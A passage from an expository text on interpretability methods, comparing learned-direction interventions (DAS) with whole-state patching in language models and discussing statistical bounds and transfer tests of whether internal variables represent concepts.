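The source and base have the same second coordinate, but swapping along the learned direction raises it by 0.354. If the whole state were swapped, the rest of the difference between source and base would cancel this increase. Swapping only along the learned direction leaves out that cancellation, which produces an extra effect of 0.207.

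If w is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but a swap halfway between Δ and w has an effect of ½. This is the dormant pathway in its pure form. When all pairs share one w and θ is its angle to the average change in the state, the largest effect of any single direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of whole-state patching. At 45 degrees this is 1.21. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

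DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so the search can keep lowering its loss after it reaches the effect that the network itself produces. At the last state, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,124 combinations of model and task in which some direction could exceed T. DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them, and its median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model.

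In six small language models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations tested. These swaps were in the residual stream, so intervening there doesn't prevent excess effects. The direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream also had a larger effect than whole-state patching, 141% compared with 124%. An excess effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, but the excess isn't evidence that it is right.

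### A film review

One of the test inputs was the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which Qwen2.5-0.5B should continue with "great". The source review has a negative adjective and verb, and its answer is "terrible". Over 100 test pairs, patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T on average, whereas patching only the direction found by DAS moved it by 0.86 T. The small whole-state effect is evidence against concluding from the DAS result that the verb's state in layer 10 carries most of the review's sentiment to the answer.

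Tanyel and Ayvaz then held attention fixed, so that each token weighted the others as it had in the base run. The effect of DAS at the verb fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Most of the effect had come from making later tokens attend more to the verb, which copying the verb's real state hardly does. In the training run they examined in detail, the direction also worked almost entirely one way, although a direction that simply carried sentiment should work both ways. It moved the answer by only 0.03 T on the half of the pairs in which the source was positive.

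The table shows average effects as multiples of T. For whole-state patching, it gives each location's effect in the best context, either its effect when patched alone or the effect it adds when researchers also patch one other part of the sentence.

| Location | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
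| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Under DAS, the verb in layer 10 has a much larger effect than the adjective in layer 2, but whole-state patching shows the reverse. Holding attention fixed makes no difference at the last state because no attention follows that state. The excess there comes directly from the geometry in the example above.

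### Changing only the objective

If the excess comes from the training objective, a different objective should remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the networks, inputs and starting directions the same, but trained DAS to bring its effect close to T instead of making the source's answer as probable as possible. With the new objective, the median distance from T at the last state was only 3%.

Inside the network, the same target, T, still produced an excess, because a single location normally contributes less than T. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers instead set the target to the effect of patching the whole state at that location. This shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but it is weaker evidence that the new direction carries the right variable, because the researchers had chosen that size as the target.

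Directions chosen without training on the effect provide a more independent check. Outside the indirect object task, swapping along the average difference between the two classes of input had 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state, and swapping along the average gradient of the log odds had 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. Whether a swap exceeds the effect of whole-state patching therefore depends on the direction, and training with cross-entropy tends to select one that exceeds it by a large margin.

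This affects how to interpret DAS's lead on CausalGym, where its published score was typically two to three times that of whole-state patching. An error in the benchmark's released code affected 19 of the 29 tasks. But on the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods beat it in 76 of 600 comparisons. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that DAS's lead is an excess effect and doesn't show that DAS locates variables better.

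### Reporting the comparison

They recommend three steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location in its best context, with a confidence interval.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the location.

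Researchers should hold attention fixed to see how much of a learned direction's effect depends on it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone can hide that a direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching, because it records only which answer scores highest. Once whole-state patching gets every pair right, a direction with three times its effect can't have a higher IIA.

A ratio close to 1 means that the learned effect is no larger than the effect the network itself produces at that location. It doesn't show that the network uses the direction. In the copying network, for example, the combination of h1 and h2 passes this check because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

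The comparison also needs suitable input pairs, because whole-state patching replaces every variable at once. In the worked swap on the small equality network, copying the whole hidden layer would have produced the source's "no" instead of the predicted "yes". Whole-state patching does badly on the city attributes for the same reason, so a higher DAS score there may show that DAS isolated the attribute rather than indicate an excess.

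Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing pairs that differ only in the variable under test, such as sentences with the same two names in opposite orders. For the equality network, the base could be (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 0, 1). The answer then changes from "no" to "yes" whether researchers copy the whole hidden layer or only the two units for the first pair. This supports the claim that the network uses those two units to compare the pairs. But swaps on inputs of 0 and 1 can't distinguish whether the units represent "same" or "distance".

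## Transfer experiments: does the variable keep its role on new inputs?

To tell "same" from "distance", a researcher has to test inputs on which the two predict different answers. Held-out testing rarely does this, although researchers often describe a variable that passes it as one that generalizes. That word covers three kinds of extension, and each supports a different claim:

- **New samples** come from the tested distribution, such as more random objects for the equality network. Success shows that the score wasn't a fluke of the pairs the researcher happened to draw.
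- **New surface forms** change something that shouldn't matter to the task, such as the names in a sentence or the currency of a price. Success shows that the variable doesn't depend on that feature.
- **New tasks** use the same concept for something else. Success shows that the variable has more than one of the uses that people make of the concept.

### What a confidence bound covers

An IIA measured on a sample of swaps is only an estimate. Asiaee treats it as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate lies within

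√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true value. For 1,000 swaps, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A margin of one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This bound fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore recommends a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often anyone checks it. In one version, each possible value of the true average is assigned an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, its gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the sequence rules out any value whose gambler has reached $20.

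The betting version needs far fewer swaps than a simpler confidence sequence when nearly all swaps succeed. Asiaee tested it on a network that recognizes handwritten digits and a simplified copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The betting version needed 64 swaps to establish that the two networks agreed at least 90% of the time, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141.

Choosing the best of several results also makes a bound too optimistic. If a researcher searches 24 layers with 1,000 swaps each and reports the highest score, dividing the 5% chance of error among the layers corrects for this and widens the margin from 4.3 to 5.9 points.

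A bound of this kind applies only to the distributions it was calculated for. The simplified digit network agreed with the original after 99% of interventions when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but after only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method addresses how to estimate a quantity and leaves open whether the high-level model captures the right causal structure. For example, the small equality network's IIA of 100% has no sampling error, because it covers every swap on inputs of 0 and 1, but that doesn't make "same" the right label.

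### New names, old artefacts

In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on indirect object identification, the result depended on which inputs were held out. Their flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new too. The position of the repeated name doesn't depend on who the people are, so a map that had isolated that position should have worked for any names.

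This failure is evidence against the map, but it doesn't establish that the network lacks the variable. The untrained network had no learned variable to find, but a trained one might have a usable variable for position that the map missed because recognizing the training names was easier. Before concluding that the variable is absent, researchers should try a simpler map or train the map on a wider range of names.

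Success with new names would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because tests with new names can reveal only errors that depend on names. The dormant pathway in GPT-2 still worked on sentences with new names, objects and places. The copying network from the previous section shows how a misleading direction can pass such tests. For input x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3. Suppose a researcher finds the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 using only the numbers 1 to 5, then tests it with 100 as the base and 7 as the source. The swap changes the hidden state from (100, 0, 100) to (53.5, −46.5, 100), and the output is 2 × (−46.5) + 100 = 7. The prediction is correct, as it would be for any two numbers.

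Held-out testing can catch mistakes that vary from one sample to another, but it misses this artefact, which comes from the network's weights and not from the sample. The excess effects of learned directions persist on held-out pairs for the same reason. A coincidence in the data, such as helpful answers always pleasing users, can also survive held-out testing, because the held-out examples share it. To expose it, the researcher has to look for cases where the coincidence doesn't hold, such as a helpful answer that displeases the user.

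### When the model is about to be wrong

Language models often become less accurate when the surface form of a task changes, and researchers can use this drop to test a variable further. If the variable is part of how the model gets the right answer, it should keep its role on the changed inputs the model answers correctly and lose it on some of those it gets wrong.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this idea to predict the errors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works roughly as follows:

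1. Use DAS to find the variable on ordinary prompts, such as questions about whether a price in dollars is within a range.
2. Take a changed prompt, such as one with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign, and record the model's answer.
3. Copy the variable from that run into runs on several ordinary prompts.
4. Check how often the results match what the high-level model predicts. A low rate suggests that the answer in step 2 was wrong.

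The researchers compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the state at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the results for one change to each of their five tasks. A score is the probability that the method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best reported score.

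| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
| City attributes, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
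| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes Huang and colleagues tried. One exception was longer prompts in the instruction task, where confidence scored 0.93 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.86.

In the price task, the probe's score on ordinary prompts was misleading. It was 0.96, higher than the simulation's 0.91, but it fell to 0.63 after the change of currency. A probe trained only on the directions that DAS had found also fell, from 0.96 to 0.69, so finding the right part of the state was not enough to make a probe transfer. The simulation held up better, probably because it uses the model's own later layers to interpret that part of the state, whereas a probe has to learn an interpretation from the training prompts.

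Huang and colleagues found that some states in early layers had a high IIA but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. They suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If two candidate states have similar IIAs, they would prefer the one that better predicts the model's errors.

This partly meets Harding's condition that a representation should explain the mistakes a network makes on its own, and it extends the Alpaca study's finding that the price variable keeps its role when the wording changes. But a variable can help predict errors even if it is mislabeled. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects from algebra to international law, and the high-level model described only their shared format, so it could help predict whether an answer about law was right without containing anything about law. In the price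 task, a variable for how far the price is above the limit would make the same predictions as a yes-or-no variable, in any currency.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

A variable might also keep its apparent role on new inputs because the network has a separate mechanism for each kind of input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words in which a short run appears twice, and after the second run it has to repeat the word that followed the first. The rule is the same for rare and common words.

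They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data. For each band, they searched five Pythia models for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to do the task. In the largest model, two circuits found with words from different bands had only 37% of their combined connections in common, and two found with words from the same band had 39% in common, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search.

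To test what the connections do, the researchers started with those that every band's circuit contained, then added those found for only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band they came from. Interchange interventions gave a similar result. In the four larger models, IIA was at least 94% whether or not the base and source came from the same band, and same-band and cross-band IIA differed by at most 0.4 points.

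The IIA result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from swapping the whole state at the last token in a late layer (for example, layer 21 of 24), where the state probably holds little besides the next word. A network with two ways of finding that word could still represent it in the same format. The transfer of connections is more informative because it concerns the steps that lead to the word.

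The transfer test must also be able to find a difference when one exists. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized pairing after the other. In six networks, they first deleted components to confirm that the rules relied on different parts. They then found that connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

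When making claims about concepts, we can't infer two variables from two circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that they looked only at connections between whole components, so different bands could still rely on different features inside a component.

### One variable across English constructions

The experiments so far changed the inputs but kept the task the same. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests a grammatical concept across quite different kinds of sentences. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", even though it comes earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "It was the boy that the man liked" also has a filler and a gap, and many linguistic theories give the two sentences a common structure.

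The researchers used DAS to find a single direction in the Pythia models that controls whether the model predicts a gap. Copying the value along this direction from "I know who the man liked" into "I know that the man liked" should make the model predict a full stop instead of a word like "him". They then tested the direction on constructions they had not used to find it. The study covered seven constructions in all, including questions, relative clauses and sentences that begin with the object for emphasis.

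Two controls tested simpler explanations. One used subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs that either take an object or don't, so the model had to choose between the same continuations for a different reason. In single-clause sentences, transfer to new constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position tested.

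Even between sentences with the same grammar, transfer was weaker when one asked about a person and the other about a thing, a difference that isn't part of the usual linguistic account. Directions found in common constructions also tended to transfer to rarer ones more than the reverse. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) interprets the results as evidence of a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

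Directions learned from one-clause sentences transferred only partly to longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said the man liked". They worked well up to "the nurse", where the sentence could still have only one clause, but became much weaker at "said" and recovered gradually toward "liked". One possible explanation, which Boguraev and colleagues point out, is that verbs like "said" differ from those in the training sentences. Another is that the direction represents something narrower than a linguist's gap, roughly "the next verb will have no object after it". The two would have identical effects in a one-clause sentence.

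Boguraev and colleagues also warn against assuming that people's concept is less tied to particular words than the model's. Hearing a sentence structure makes people more likely to use it again, and the effect is stronger if some of the words are repeated. The model might therefore resemble people in its sensitivity to particular words.

### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

A cup can be blue in reality, green in a painting and red in Alice's mistaken opinion. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that people handle all such cases the same way, by setting up a "mental space" for each and recording what is true in it. Formal theories of meaning usually treat belief, time, possibility and fiction separately, because each follows its own logic.

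In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for a shared variable in three language models with about 3 billion weights each. Their prompts gave an object one colour in reality and another in an alternative space, such as a belief or a hypothetical situation. They trained a DAS subspace on one type of alternative space to make the model give the alternative colour, then applied it unchanged to the other types.

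In Qwen2.5-3B, the subspace succeeded every time on its own type and 81–85% of the time on other types. Random subspaces of the same size succeeded 28–38% of the time across the models, so the researchers rescaled the results to make random transfer 0 and perfect transfer 1. Qwen scored 0.73, Pythia 0.89 and Falcon3 0.71. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 passed narrowly, and each had at least one of its three training runs fall below the threshold.

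Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models. Two further experiments found much sharper failures.

In one of them, each prompt described an object of a single colour and stated a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour Qwen reported did so every time but never changed who received the object. Another subspace, trained to change the recipient, did so every time and changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The effects were less separate in Falcon3, where the subspace trained to change the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

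A person who comes to think that the cup is red will both call it red and give it to Ben. On the view that a concept is its role in thinking, the first subspace has only part of the role of "the cup is red", even though it scored perfectly on the test that the researchers trained it for. Qwen might still have the whole concept if it keeps two copies of the colour, one for reporting and one for reasoning. Swapping both subspaces at once and then asking further questions about the cup would help show whether they work together.

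The other experiment combined two spaces, as in "Alice used to believe". In larger models, the subspace that selected what Alice used to believe had no effect on what she believes now, and vice versa. Only the subspace that stored the colour transferred, keeping about 90% of its full effect.

Even the successful transfers don't show that the models have a concept of belief. Steele and colleagues contrasted each alternative space, such as a belief, a painting or yesterday, with reality. A variable that meant only "use the colour that isn't the real one" would transfer between these spaces, because every prompt contains that contrast. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the model's variables for two alternative spaces can be separated. One test would use a prompt in which the cup is blue in reality, green in a painting and red according to Alice. If copying the supposed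 belief variable sometimes produced "green", the variable would not be specific to beliefs.

Transfer to many kinds of input can be evidence for or against the label given to a variable. If a variable keeps its role on inputs about beliefs, paintings and the past, it is unlikely to represent something found only in beliefs.

### How far does a concept have to transfer?

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the example of a child who can compare shapes with faces but not with arrows to argue that a state must generalize to count as representing a concept. If we say that she represents sameness, we predict that she will succeed with arrows too, provided she can tell them apart.

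The proviso about telling arrows apart is essential because people often misapply concepts they clearly have. For example, most people judge two equal lines to be different lengths when arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions, but nobody concludes that they lack the concept of sameness. They make the mistake when estimating the lengths, before comparing them, and a ruler will usually change their answer.

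Failures of reasoning are harder to excuse in this way. Many adults can check whether people in a bar are obeying the rule "if you are drinking beer, you must be over 18", but make mistakes with a rule of the same form about letters and numbers, even though they can read the letters and numbers. Applied strictly, the argument about arrows would imply that these adults understand "if" only within a limited domain. That may be true in some sense, but then a network with a similarly limited variable would understand its concept no less than they understand "if".

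For a claim that a network shares a human concept, it is therefore more reasonable to expect the variable to work about as widely as the concept does in people, and to fail in similar places for similar reasons, than to require perfect transfer. This standard is demanding in practice because it requires data on people's mistakes as well as the network's. None of the transfer experiments above compared the two sets of mistakes directly.

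Interchange interventions can help explain why a network fails on new inputs. Suppose a network compares shapes and faces correctly but fails with shapes and arrows. A researcher can copy the value of the variable for "the second pair matches" from a run on faces into a run on arrows.

- If the answer becomes correct, later layers can use the variable for arrows. The network's mistake was in computing it, and a probe could then check whether the network had told the arrows apart at all.
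- If the answer stays wrong, later layers probably don't use the variable when the input contains arrows, so a narrower label such as "the faces match" fits it better.

The number of new domains matters less than whether any of them distinguishes the variable from the closest alternative. For the small equality network, testing more domains that a sensor records as 0 or 1 would never distinguish "same" from "distance", but the single input (1, 0, 0.5, 0.501), which the network gets wrong, does.

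A person looking at two almost identical grey patches beside a black one and a white one might make the same mistake, but probably because they failed to see the small difference. The network receives the exact numbers and correctly computes a difference of 0.001, yet still outputs "no".
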